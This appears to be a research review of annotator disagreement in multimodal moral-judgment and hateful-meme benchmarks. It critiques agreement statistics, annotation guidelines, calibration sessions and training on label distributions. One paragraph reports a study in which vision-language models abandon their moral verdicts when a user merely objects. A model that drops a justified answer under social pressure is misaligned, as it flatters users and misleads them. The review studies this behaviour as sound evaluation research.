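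Han and colleagues conclude that building a good benchmark of this kind requires human annotators. The numbers support having people judge the finished items, but they don't show that ChatGPT's moral judgment was wrong 70% of the time. ChatGPT judged a written setting, while the annotators saw a picture whose description was only the closest match to it. If ChatGPT condemned reading while "driving a car" and the search returned a photograph of a parked car, both ChatGPT and the annotators could be right.

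A later test suggests that this mattered. The team gave ChatGPT an accurate description of each picture and let it choose among the same three verdicts as the annotators. ChatGPT had judged every situation wrong in the earlier screening, but it now agreed with the annotators on 60% of those they had unanimously called okay. The new instructions may explain part of the change, and the move from a written setting to an actual picture probably explains some of it too.

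The model was still useful for proposing situations that people had struggled to invent. A project could reasonably have a model suggest items and several people judge each one in its final form. Newer models would probably make fewer screening errors than GPT-3.5 did, but a project would still need human verdicts to count them.

### Why was agreement higher in MM-SCALE?

Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *MM-SCALE*. Their collection has 8,444 AI-generated pictures and 21,977 scenarios, or about 2.6 actions per picture. The settings came from Commonsense NormBank, an existing collection of written everyday norms. Three annotators rated each action from 1 (very unacceptable) to 5 (very acceptable) and labeled whether each rating was grounded in the text, the image or both. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74 for the ratings and 0.71 for the grounding labels.

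The written actions probably explain some of this. For one picture of a home, annotators gave a 5 when Mark lets Catherine leave and makes his own dinner, and a 2 when he forces her to stay and cook for him. The word "forces" is nearly enough to determine the low rating. A collection with many clearly good and clearly bad actions will have a high alpha, because annotators can agree on the broad ordering even if their ratings differ by a point. Unanimity in NormLens is a stricter test, because it requires every annotator to give the same verdict.

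Some ratings are hard to understand. For a dark outdoor scene, annotators gave "bringing a flashlight" a 2, the same rating they gave going outside when it is too dark. Park and colleagues see a tension between caution and personal freedom. But it's hard to think of a norm against flashlights, so the annotators may have been rating how safe the whole situation looked.

An earlier version of the paper, which describes 32,212 scenarios, mentions two other practices that would raise agreement. Annotators were told to rely mainly on the text when a picture looked ambiguous or distorted, so they relied less on the pictures most likely to divide them. The team also dropped about 5% of the data because the ratings varied too much (a standard deviation above 1.2). Putting those scenarios back would probably lower alpha by a few hundredths. Both versions give alphas of 0.74 and 0.71, although the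 later one has about a third fewer scenarios, so it is unclear which set the figures describe.

The system also compared annotators' ratings with those of a vision-language model and asked an annotator to reconfirm when the two differed by at least one point. This happened for 5,284 scenarios (24%), and annotators changed their ratings in 366 of them. That is under 2% of all scenarios, too few to explain the high alpha.

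The 24% is surprisingly low. The models that the team tested later were off by 1.2 to 1.6 points on average, which suggests that a model would differ from annotators by a point or more most of the time. The system may have covered only some of the scenarios. Or annotators may have seen the model's rating before settling on their own, since the earlier version describes them as agreeing or disagreeing with its predictions. If three annotators all saw the same number, their ratings could have moved closer together without any of them needing to reconfirm. To test this, the team could hide the model's ratings from a random half of the annotators and compare alpha between the halves.

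### Did the pictures change people's ratings?

In the earlier version, Park and colleagues report that 68% of human judgments shifted after people saw the picture. They got this figure by comparing their annotators' ratings with the labels that came with Commonsense NormBank, which used a different scale. Nobody rated the same action before and after seeing a picture, so the figure is not strong evidence that pictures change moral verdicts.

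The grounding labels provide a useful check. If pictures caused the shifts, scenarios that annotators judged from the text should have shifted much less often than scenarios they judged from the picture. The counts in the earlier version show almost no difference:

| What annotators relied on | More acceptable than the source label | About the same | Less acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 34% | 18% | 48% |
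| Text | 35% | 18% | 47% |
| Both | 33% | 18% | 50% |

Most of the shifts therefore seem to come from something other than the picture, such as the new scale or the different annotators. The current version finds the same pattern and uses the shifts only to describe the data. The pictures may still have changed many individual ratings, but this comparison cannot show how many.

Annotators also agreed less about whether they had used the picture when the scenario relied on it. Agreement on these grounding labels was 61% for scenarios that relied on the image and 82% for those that relied on text. With three labels, an alpha of 0.71 requires at least 81% of label pairs to match, so these percentages probably count something stricter, such as all three annotators agreeing. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to visual cues being more ambiguous than words. The labels "image" and "both" are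 also hard to tell apart, because an annotator always needs the words to know which action to rate.

Annotators can agree on a verdict but disagree about its source. Two annotators can both rate an action 4 while one attributes the rating to the picture and the other to the text. To find out whether pictures divide people morally, one would compare the spread of ratings between grounding labels, but Park and colleagues give only an overall standard deviation of 0.68. Anyone with the three individual ratings for each scenario could calculate the spread for each label, though scenarios that rely on pictures may also differ in what annotators have to judge.

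One comparison suggests that the look of a picture may affect how people judge an action. About half of the pictures came from the image generator Stable Diffusion and half from DALL-E 3. The share of scenarios with a given rating differed between the two by up to 15.7 percentage points, with the largest differences for actions with low ratings. But the generators illustrated different sets of scenarios, so the actions could explain the gap. A better test would use both generators to draw the same setting and ask different annotators to rate the same action with each picture.

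Annotators for both NormLens and MM-SCALE came from a few English-speaking countries, so neither dataset can show national differences like those found in labels for hateful memes.

### Do models use the picture?

Park and colleagues tested six vision-language models on MM-SCALE: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may score differently.

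The main test compared two actions in the same picture, using only pairs whose average human ratings differed by at least one point. A model was right if it gave the higher rating to the action that people preferred. A tie counted as half right, so guessing would score 0.50. The models scored between 0.53 and 0.62 depending on the prompt, compared with a human reference of 0.72. The large commercial models did no better than the small open ones, although their scores have a margin of error of about 0.06.

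Ties limited the models' scores. The models used fewer points on the scale when the team asked them to reason before answering. The share of Claude Opus 4.7's ratings in its two most-used categories rose from 63% to 79%. Using fewer points produces more ties, which pull a score toward 0.50 even if the model could have ordered the two actions correctly in a direct comparison.

The human reference of 0.72 is lower than expected from an alpha of 0.74. If errors are independent and bell-shaped, a rough calculation gives about 85% to 90% as the share of such pairs that one annotator should order the same way as the other two. Annotators may agree less about actions in the same picture than about the whole collection, where the actions differ more, or the reference may have been measured under different conditions from the original task. Either way, 0.72 is a modest target, and a model that reached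 it would still often disagree with the average annotator.

To find out whether models relied on the pictures, the team used GPT-4o to assess what each verdict depended on, based on the model's written reasoning. Across five models and 500 scenarios, between 55% and 77% of the reasoning was "under-grounded", apparently meaning that it made less use of the picture than the annotators had. A model could describe a picture at length and still base its verdict on the written action.

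The team then asked the models for new ratings after removing the evidence their reasoning seemed to rest on. When that evidence was the picture, replacing it with a gray patch changed the rating by at least one point only 31% to 44% of the time. When it was the action, replacing the text with a generic placeholder changed the rating 49% to 66% of the time.

Park and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models rely on the text. The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because the text contains the action the model has to rate. A model can still judge "forcing someone to make dinner" without the picture, but it has nothing specific to judge if the text is removed. People might also rely more on the text. Repeating the gray-patch test with annotators would show how much the picture should matter.

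*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding pictures to simulated dilemmas substantially changed models' moral decisions and overrode the safer reasoning they showed with text alone. This seems to be the opposite of the previous problem, but the two findings are compatible because a picture can change a model's answer even if the model ignores the detail that a person would consider decisive. For example, a model might judge the woman with the book on her steering wheel more leniently because the scene looks peaceful, without considering whether the car is moving.

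### Pictures without a stated action

When the action isn't stated, annotators also have to decide what to judge. In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) asked students to label 200 pictures using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each concern, the students marked whether a picture showed a virtue, a vice or neither. Three students judged each picture, except where the team excluded one student whose answers hardly varied.

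| Concern | Alpha | Pictures with a consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.42 | 85% |
| Purity | 0.40 | 94% |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 88% |
| Authority | 0.22 | 84% |
| Fairness | 0.18 | 95% |

Condez and colleagues connect the low alpha for fairness with research suggesting that views of fairness vary between cultures. But fairness also has the highest share of pictures with a consensus. The most likely explanation is that the students marked most pictures as neutral on fairness, which lowers alpha just as rare hateful memes lower kappa. Fairness is hard to see in a photograph. For example, a picture of two people exchanging money doesn't show whether the price was fair.

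The estimates are also imprecise. The margin for fairness is ±0.145, almost as large as the alpha itself. Condez and colleagues told the students to answer quickly and trust their first impressions because, in the theory, moral judgments are fast and intuitive. These instructions may have added to the disagreement. Quick answers are suitable for studying intuition, but they make it harder to tell whether students disagreed because their moral outlooks differ or because someone missed a detail.

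These alphas are far below the 0.74 in MM-SCALE. The written actions in MM-SCALE may explain the gap, because words narrow down what a picture is about. But the gap could also arise because the MM-SCALE annotators used a five-point scale, had no instruction to hurry and rated many actions that were clearly good or bad. A direct test would show the same pictures to two groups and name the action for only one of them.

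### What happens when a benchmark has one correct verdict?

Some benchmarks avoid the question of disagreement by giving every item one correct answer. For *MM-MoralBench*, Yan and colleagues started with 116 short descriptions of moral violations from a standard psychological test. GPT-4o wrote ten variants of each with different people and places, making 1,160 scenarios. An image generator drew the setting, and a speech bubble contained the main character's words. To make a morally acceptable version of a scenario, the team kept the picture and replaced the words.

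Three annotators voted on which pictures and dialogues to use, checking for visual defects and a poor fit with the scenario. They did not vote on whether the behavior was wrong. That verdict follows from how the team made the item, and nobody checked whether people looking at the final picture would agree with it.

The NormLens results show why this check matters, although the risk is probably lower here because Yan and colleagues began with established examples of wrongdoing, while Han and colleagues had ChatGPT invent situations in which a harmless action would become wrong. Still, an illustration or a line of dialogue can add an excuse that the original description lacked. For example, a character who sounds frightened when refusing to help may strike some viewers as less blameworthy.

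The design also limits what the benchmark can show about settings, because the acceptable and unacceptable versions have the same picture and a model can distinguish them only by the words. A test of whether a setting overturns a norm would keep the words "reading a book" and replace the sofa in the picture with a car.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MORALISE*, object to benchmarks that rely heavily on AI-generated pictures because such pictures are less realistic, so they use real ones. Their collection contains 2,528 items on 13 moral topics, and experts labeled each as "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong", according to Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*. Real photographs make the settings more natural, but a single label hides any disagreement.

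Rabby and colleagues used both benchmarks to test whether models abandon a moral verdict when a user objects without offering new evidence. Across 13 models, the verdict changed on an average of 23% of *MORALISE* items and 33% of *MM-MoralBench* items. If the first answer matched the official label, they counted the change as a new error. Changing an answer for no reason is a weakness on any item, but calling the new answer an error assumes that the official label is right. Reasonable people disagree about cases like reading at a concert, so either answer could be defensible.

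A similar problem affects comparisons between moral topics. InternVL3-38B, one of the models that Yan and colleagues tested, scored 0.75 on care and 0.49 on sanctity, their term for purity. They conclude that current models neglect sanctity and diverge from human consensus. The lower score could also arise because people disagree more about the sanctity items, which would make the official answers less reliable. Condez and colleagues' results are slight evidence against this, since their students agreed about purity almost as much as about care. Asking several people to judge the finished items would settle whether they disagree more about sanctity.

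Researchers can also avoid disagreement by removing unclear pictures. Condez and colleagues trained their model on an existing database of 2,941 pictures rated by 2,716 people, after dropping 540 pictures whose average ratings fell near a boundary on every moral concern. This gives the model cleaner examples but removes cases that would teach it where people's judgments become uncertain. An average near the middle of the scale can mean that everyone found a picture neutral or that half found it admirable and half found it shameful.

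Han and colleagues handled disagreement more openly. They published the situations that split annotators and scored models separately on the two-way splits, counting an answer as right if it matched any annotator's. They didn't score the three-way splits, since every possible answer would have been right. The match-any-annotator rule doesn't penalize a model for giving a minority answer, but it is very lenient. Random guessing scores 67% on the two-way splits, and a model gets the same credit for matching one annotator as for matching four.

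## How much disagreement comes from the instructions, and how much can better ones remove?

Instructions often ask annotators for one word, such as "hateful" or "unsafe", when several different judgments could decide the answer. For the self-checkout meme, an annotator might consider:

- whether the joke is rude
- whether it degrades old people as a group
- whether its maker meant to belittle them
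- whether an old person who saw it would feel hurt
- whether a platform should remove it

The answers can differ, so if the guidelines don't specify which question counts, two people who interpret the meme the same way can give it opposite labels.

Better instructions can remove much of this disagreement. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment with tweets, annotators who applied detailed guidelines disagreed roughly three quarters less than those who gave their own view. The evidence for image-text items is less direct and comes mostly from projects that split a broad question into narrower ones or recorded what annotators thought the question meant.

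### Separating tone from content

*Beyond Hate* separates tone from content in 2,030 memes, a random 21% of the Hateful Memes dataset. "Incivility" is a problem of tone and covers rude, disrespectful or dismissive behavior toward others, as well as opinions expressed with an intensity that breaks social norms. "Intolerance" is a problem of content and covers material that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, segregation, hateful or violent speech, and stereotypes that serve to disqualify people or groups.

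| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

Incivility and intolerance usually occur together, but 19% of the memes have only one of them. Swearing about the weather in a meme could be uncivil without being intolerant, while a polite claim that some group should not vote would still be intolerant.

These figures give a rough idea of how much disagreement one vague word could cause. If two annotators agreed about the tone and content of every meme, but one used "hateful" to mean uncivil and the other used it to mean intolerant, they would disagree on 19% of the memes and have a kappa of about 0.61. Kiela and colleagues' annotators agreed somewhat more than that, presumably because their definition and training had brought their ideas of "hateful" closer together.

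The original "hateful" labels match the new intolerance labels on 89% of memes and the incivility labels on 80%, so they follow content more than tone. The main exception is political intolerance, such as calling for the elimination of political opponents. Of the 63 memes with this label, only 35% were originally labeled hateful, the same share as in the whole sample. The original definition doesn't protect political views, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But someone using the everyday sense of "hateful" would probably have applied it to more of these memes.

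### Did the calibration session raise agreement?

Two experts and a trained non-expert labeled the memes for *Beyond Hate*. After an introduction to the theory and guidelines, they labeled the whole sample. They held a calibration session to align their interpretations, then did a second round of labeling on the memes the two experts had disagreed about. A majority vote decided the final labels.

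| Pair of annotators | Incivility: raw agreement | Incivility: kappa | Intolerance: raw agreement | Intolerance: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 88% | 0.77 | 90% | 0.78 |
| First expert and non-expert | 71% | 0.39 | 67% | 0.37 |
| Second expert and non-expert | 69% | 0.38 | 69% | 0.42 |

*Beyond Hate* does not specify whether these scores were measured before or after the calibration session. If they were measured before it, the experts agreed closely using the guidelines alone, and the final labels are probably more consistent than the table suggests.

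If the scores come from after the second round, they partly reflect how the team chose which memes to revisit. The experts relabeled only the memes they had disagreed about, so the second round could hardly have lowered their agreement. Even if they had relabeled those memes by tossing coins, they would have agreed on about half of them, which would have raised an initial agreement of 76% (a kappa of about 0.5) to 88%.

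The non-expert's scores are easier to interpret because the team did not choose the second-round memes based on that person's disagreements. These scores are low, and they probably better reflect how well the guidelines work for a newcomer. But with only one non-expert, it is impossible to tell whether the guidelines or that person caused them.

The non-expert also had more influence than the scores might suggest, casting the deciding vote whenever the experts still disagreed. If the table describes the final votes, this happened on 12% of memes for incivility and 10% for intolerance.

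Separating tone from content made the labels more informative, but it's unclear whether it made annotators agree more. A team could find out by randomly assigning similar annotators to answer either a single question about hate or separate questions about tone and content.

### How finer labels changed model errors

The team also trained two small vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, on the old and new labels. The models missed fewer harmful memes when trained to detect intolerance instead of hatefulness, but they flagged more harmless ones.

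| Model | Target | Harmful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 36% | 9% |

LLaVA's accuracy rose only from 73% to 75%, so the change mostly traded one kind of error for another. That might suit a platform that worries more about missing abuse than about removing harmless jokes.

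The Qwen result is harder to attribute to the new labels. Its error rates for intolerance imply an accuracy of about 81%, which matches what *Beyond Hate* reports for a model trained on the old and new labels together. The model trained on the new labels alone scored 76%. The table may therefore show the effect of combining the two sets of labels.

Combining them also raised Qwen's accuracy on hatefulness from 77% to 82%. But the test set had only about 400 memes, and when the team repeated the training with different random starting points, accuracy on a separate set of memes varied by more than this gain. GPT-5.1, which had no special training, missed 17% of hateful memes and 16% of intolerant ones, so a broad label doesn't always make a model miss most harmful content.

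### The maker's intent or the annotator's reaction

Guidelines also have to specify whose point of view counts. In *BanglaMemeX*, Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) told three linguistics students to label 3,000 Bangla memes by what the maker apparently meant, whether or not the students agreed with it. One meme, which presents daily prayer as holding back life's hardships, is labeled "motivational". Under this instruction, an annotator who found the meme preachy should still have chosen that label.

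The students had to choose one dominant reading per meme. When several seemed plausible, they were to pick the one best supported by common Bangla cultural understanding. They practiced on 50 memes and discussed their disagreements before starting the main task. Fleiss' kappa for individual labels ranged from 0.60 for "very positive" to 0.81 for "hateful offensive".

These instructions suit a study of what memes communicate, but they also hide some disagreement, because an annotator who sees two good readings can report only one. The three students were aged 21 to 24 and came from the same university department, so they may have shared an idea of "common understanding" that other Bangla speakers would not have. They also had to infer the maker's intent from each meme, and in Sun and colleagues' dataset the majority sometimes got the intent wrong.

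The instructions for DIVE, the dataset of AI-generated pictures and their prompts, took nearly the opposite approach. They asked annotators for their "genuine opinion" and told them to draw on their own values and experiences. An annotator following the *BanglaMemeX* instructions might call the self-checkout meme inoffensive because its maker seems to be teasing a colleague, but call it offensive under DIVE's because their own father struggles with self-checkouts.

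A project can also mix the two questions by accident. In one prompt for AI models, Sakib and colleagues ask whether a meme could offend anyone, which is a question about its effect. But they score the answer against labels that record the maker's intent, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly recognizing that an innocent joke might upset someone.

### What safety definitions leave out

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, studied 5,372 optional comments from the DIVE annotators. The form asked whether a picture was violent, sexual, stereotyped or harmful in some other way. The comments show that annotators were also considering things these categories did not cover well:

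- **Emotion:** Annotators mentioned fear 233 times. Nearly half of these comments concerned violent pictures, but the next largest group concerned pictures that annotators had marked as not harmful. A picture can apparently frighten someone who doesn't consider it harmful.
- **Picture quality:** One annotator dismissed a distorted face as a harmless flaw. Another took a distorted face in a different picture as a sign of pain.
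- **The prompt:** The instructions asked about the picture, but some annotators also judged the request behind it. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."
- **Who might be harmed:** Annotators rated harm to themselves and to "other people", but the instructions didn't specify which people. Some may have pictured children, others the group in the picture or the general public.

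One pair shows how these considerations can divide annotators. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", the AI model produced an image of a man who appeared to be covered in blood. Twenty-eight annotators called the picture violent and four called it harmless. Some pointed out that the prompt described the red substance as paint. The guidelines should specify whether the prompt can make such a picture acceptable, but annotators had to decide this for themselves.

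Wang and colleagues suggest asking about distortion separately. They also suggest letting annotators record a secondary harm as well as a primary one, because in the comments nudity sometimes overshadowed other concerns such as stereotypes.

The comments can't show how common each concern was among all annotators, because a third left no comments and the 90 most active, about 14% of all annotators, wrote at least 35% of them. Image distortions should matter less as image generators improve.

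Wang and colleagues also used an AI model to find moral language in the comments. Comments about care or purity were associated with lower agreement, but this result is tentative because, when they tested the model on Reddit posts, human annotators had given the purity label to only 31% of the posts that the model labeled as being about purity.

### The same definitions in a different layout

Labels can change even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 US annotators to five versions of a form. Everyone read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and each version covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three annotators per tweet.

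| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

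The share of hate speech labels varied by 6.7 percentage points across the layouts, or about 600 labels out of 9,000. On the single screen, annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or thought too hard about the difference between the categories. In the last two layouts, annotators said yes less often to whichever question came second, perhaps because they were tired. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

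The effect might be smaller in an ordinary sample, because the team chose many tweets that had divided earlier annotators. They did not test pictures. Fatigue could matter more with image-text items, which give annotators more to examine, but that is a guess.

These results don't show that some layouts cause more disagreement among annotators than others. Everyone in a project usually sees the same form, so its layout can shift all of their labels in the same direction without lowering agreement. This shift causes problems when someone compares datasets that used different forms, or treats the share of items labeled hateful as a fact about the platform.

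*Beyond Hate* cites this experiment as evidence that clarity and agreement are highest when annotators judge tone and content at the same time. But Kern and colleagues compared labels between layouts and did not report how well annotators agreed within each one. They also concluded that no layout was clearly best.

### What expert feedback can correct

Annotators can also misunderstand clear guidelines or forget to apply them. *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) describes how an expert supervised a campaign to identify 22 persuasion techniques in memes. Two annotators labeled each meme separately, first from its text and then from the whole meme. They then met with a third person to agree on a joint answer. Each week, the expert checked 100 joint answers and discussed the errors with the team.

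Individual annotators' average kappa with the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 over the campaign, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for the joint answers. Discussion seems to have helped considerably, but the joint answers may have influenced the expert's labels if the expert saw those answers before relabeling the memes.

In weeks when annotators agreed more with each other, they did not reliably agree more with the expert. This is only weak evidence that agreement between annotators is a poor guide to agreement with the expert, because the analysis covered only about 13 weeks. With so few data points, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant.

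The expert's checks also showed which errors were most common:

| Error in the joint answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Missed a technique | 1,102 |
| Named a technique that was absent | 706 |
| Confused one technique with another in the same text | 193 |

Feedback seemed to help more when annotators labelled techniques that weren't in the meme than when they missed techniques that were. The first kind of error rose sharply in certain weeks and fell after the expert discussed it, while annotators kept missing techniques throughout the campaign. Bassi and colleagues suggest that annotators labelled absent techniques because they misunderstood the definitions, which an expert can correct. Annotators may have missed techniques because of overload, lapses in attention or different readings of the meme.

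The study had no comparison group without feedback, though, and an unusually bad week is often followed by a better one anyway. The expert could also be wrong, since the team checked the expert's labels only informally. Still, the pattern fits Dimitrov and colleagues' earlier finding that most differences arose because one annotator had overlooked something. If that is the main problem, having annotators look for fewer techniques at a time may help more than rewriting the definitions.

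Expert supervision is expensive, so Bassi and colleagues propose scheduling it according to the annotators' error rate. They assume that discussing Z errors reduces an error rate of p to p / (1 + bZ), where b represents how quickly annotators learn. With the values they chose, better timing would make the campaign about 14% cheaper. They haven't tested the schedule in a real campaign.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

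When agreement is low, longer guidelines will help if annotators are answering different questions, but other causes of disagreement need other remedies.

| Cause | Possible remedy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A short factual note | The note may suggest a verdict |
| Several questions in one | Separate questions about what the item shows and whether it is wrong | More work, and the order may affect answers |
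| Ambiguity | Grounding labels and a question about the target | These identify different readings but don't settle them |
| Overlooked details | Feedback, breaks or shorter lists | Some details will still escape notice |
| Different values | Keep every vote | The item may have no single correct label |

**Context notes.** A note explaining a reference can help someone who would otherwise miss the point. *MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed et al., 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 1,000 South Asian memes, with and without a short note on their cultural background. The notes raised the average score for similarity between the models' explanations and human-written ones from 44.6 to 56.4, though some of this gain may have come from models repeating the notes. Notes helped less with wordplay and similar language problems. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they resolved 17% of these errors in English, 39%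 in Bengali and none in Hindi.

This evidence is about models, and people might use notes differently. A note for annotators should give the fact without the conclusion. For the Cologne meme, a note could mention the New Year's Eve assaults, but adding that the meme attacks refugees would answer the question for them.

Instructions can ask about the facts and the norm separately. Annotators who see someone reading in a car could first answer whether the car is moving, then whether reading there is acceptable. If they disagree only on the second question, they probably differ about the norm. Separate questions in NormLens would have shown how many of the disagreements were about the facts.

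Grounding labels, which MM-SCALE also collected, can reveal different readings. If one annotator chooses "text" and another chooses "both", the second may have noticed something in the picture that the first missed. But two annotators who choose "both" can still read the item differently. Asking them who the joke is about would catch some of these cases.

Annotators may know the reference, agree on what the item shows and still disagree about whether it is harmful. More discussion might produce a single label, but not necessarily a better one. Wang and colleagues report that, for one DIVE pair involving a racial slur, all the Black annotators called the picture safe and everyone else called it unsafe. Keeping the individual votes preserves that pattern, which a forced consensus would have erased.

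A project that needs a single label can still keep the votes annotators cast before any discussion. Bassi and colleagues released the individual, joint and expert labels from their annotation campaign, so other researchers can see what changed at each stage.

### Does training only teach annotators to conform?

One objection to detailed guidelines and calibration sessions is that they teach annotators to reproduce the dataset builder's view. If the builder overlooks a kind of harm, trained annotators may all overlook it too. Wang and colleagues warn that rigid categories can hide disagreement and merge different ideas of harm.

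Calibration can also leave shared assumptions unexamined. The experts for *Beyond Hate* reviewed again only the memes they had disagreed on, so the second round would not have caught a meme that both had misjudged in the same way.

But in a rule-based task, conformity is the aim. A platform that bans attacks on religious groups needs moderators to apply the ban consistently, whatever they think of it. Otherwise, whether a post stays up depends on who reviews it. Bassi and colleagues make a similar point about labelling persuasion techniques, which leaves some room for interpretation but still requires annotators to follow basic rules. Wang and colleagues also accept that policy-based evaluation is necessary, and propose using annotators' comments alongside it.

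The reply is convincing as long as the team presents the labels as applications of its rule, not as evidence of what people in general find hateful. A team that wants both kinds of information could ask trained annotators to apply the rule and ask a separate, more varied group for their own views of the same items. Where the two sets of labels differ, the team could decide whether to change the rule or defend it.

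The team should also give the final guidelines to new annotators who did not attend the calibration session. If the new annotators agree with the original ones, the guidelines work as written. If not, the original annotators may have relied on an understanding they reached in discussion but never wrote down.

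## What should vision-language models learn from labels on which people disagree?

Better instructions can't remove every disagreement, so anyone who trains a vision-language model has to decide what it should learn from a split vote. Many teams train only on the majority label.

### What a majority label discards

Suppose 60% of a population would call the self-checkout meme demeaning and 40% would call it harmless. A team shows the meme to a few randomly chosen people and keeps the majority label.

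| Annotators | Chance the label is "harmless" | Chance all annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 28% |
| 5 | 32% | 9% |
| 25 | 15% | Almost zero |

Suppose 60% of people would label a meme harmful and 40% would not. The majority label from three randomly chosen annotators would reflect the minority view about a third of the time, and adding two more annotators would barely lower that rate. All three would agree 28% of the time, which would make the meme look like a clear case.

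A panel of 25 finds the majority view more reliably than a panel of three, but its majority labels are a worse guide to how many people hold that view. A model trained on many memes like this one learns how often the label is "demeaning". That is 65% of the time with panels of three, fairly close to the 60% of people who hold that view, and 85% with panels of 25.

### Training on the label distribution

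The alternative is to train on the label distribution, or on every individual vote, which has the same effect on average. Models usually learn by reducing log loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the label that a person chose. If a model gives "demeaning" a probability of q, its expected loss on one random person's vote is:

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q is 0.6. If the team keeps only the majority label, "demeaning", the loss is −ln q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1.

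| Model's probability of "demeaning" | Loss on individual votes | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A prediction of 0.99 has a large loss under one method and almost none under the other. The difference between 1.85 and 0.67 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting the wrong distribution.

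A label distribution based on a few votes is still a rough estimate. With six annotators, the share who call this meme demeaning has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A model can average out some of this noise by learning from many similar memes, but the votes on any one meme are a poor training target.

### Can systems predict how people will vote on a meme?

EXIST, a series of competitions on detecting sexism in social media, has tested this on memes since 2024. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues balanced each meme's six annotators by gender and by three age groups, and released every vote (*Overview of EXIST 2024*, 2024). Competitors predict whether a meme is sexist, whether its maker expresses sexism or condemns it, and which kinds of sexism it contains.

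The organizers' "soft" evaluation compares a system's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label. Their "hard" evaluation compares a single answer with the majority label and leaves out memes that have none. Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila (2026) report in *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* that this removes 835 of the 3,984 training memes (21%) for the question about intent. They write that a label needed more than two of the six votes to qualify. With three labels, only a 2–2–2 split would leave none qualifying, so many of the 835 were probably 3–3 ties.

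*Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) describes the official score, which gives more credit for matching rare labels and penalizes confusing "sexist" with "not sexist" more than confusing two kinds of sexism. On the normalized version, a perfect match scores 1, while predicting the same average vote shares for every meme scores 0.28 in the soft evaluation of intent.

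Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) submitted one of that year's best entries, described in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*. They used a Google model to turn each meme's picture and text into 768 numbers, then trained a small network to predict the vote shares from those numbers by minimizing KL divergence.

| Question | Soft rank | Soft score | Hard rank | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it sexist? | 4th | 0.54 | 14th | 0.64 |
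| What is the maker's intent? | 4th | 0.43 | 12th | 0.50 |
| Which kinds of sexism? | 1st | 0.35 | 8th | 0.42 |

Fasulo and colleagues conclude that predicting a distribution and making good decisions are related but distinct goals. Their system answered "sexist" whenever it gave that label a probability of at least 0.5, a cutoff they did not tune.

The ranks exaggerate the gap somewhat, because more systems entered the hard evaluation. On intent, Munisamy and colleagues count 118 soft entries and 187 hard ones, so 4th place is in the top 4% and 12th place is in the top 7%. Their own system, by contrast, placed better relative to the field in the hard evaluation (49th) than in the soft one (40th), even though they had trained it mainly on vote shares.

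Systems are far from predicting the votes on kinds of sexism, where the winning score was 0.35. People also agree least here, and *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* gives a kappa of only 0.10 for the category covering misogyny and non-sexual violence. But a score of 1 isn't realistic, because it would require predicting the votes of six particular people. Even a system that perfectly predicted the views of the whole population would get some of those votes wrong by chance.

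### What changes when only the training labels change?

Munisamy and colleagues trained the same model in three ways and tested each version on 598 memes. The model read only the memes' text.

| Trained on | Soft score | Hard score | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Vote shares | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Training on vote shares more than doubled the soft score. Munisamy and colleagues also say that training on majority labels improves hard-label accuracy, but only the F1 scores support this. On the competition's own hard score, the model trained on vote shares did slightly better.

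The two versions also differed in more than their labels. When training on majority labels, the team gave extra weight to the rarest answer, that a meme condemns sexism. This helps average F1, which counts every answer equally, but hurts the soft score by distorting the predicted shares, so the weighting could explain some of the differences in both columns. The majority-label version was also trained on fewer memes, because the team could not use those without a majority label. All of these results come from a single split of the data, so I would trust the large gap in soft scores more than the small gaps elsewhere.

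The test also shows that a model can learn to be underconfident. Making the combined model's probabilities more extreme after training raised its soft score from 0.317 to 0.326 and improved its calibration.

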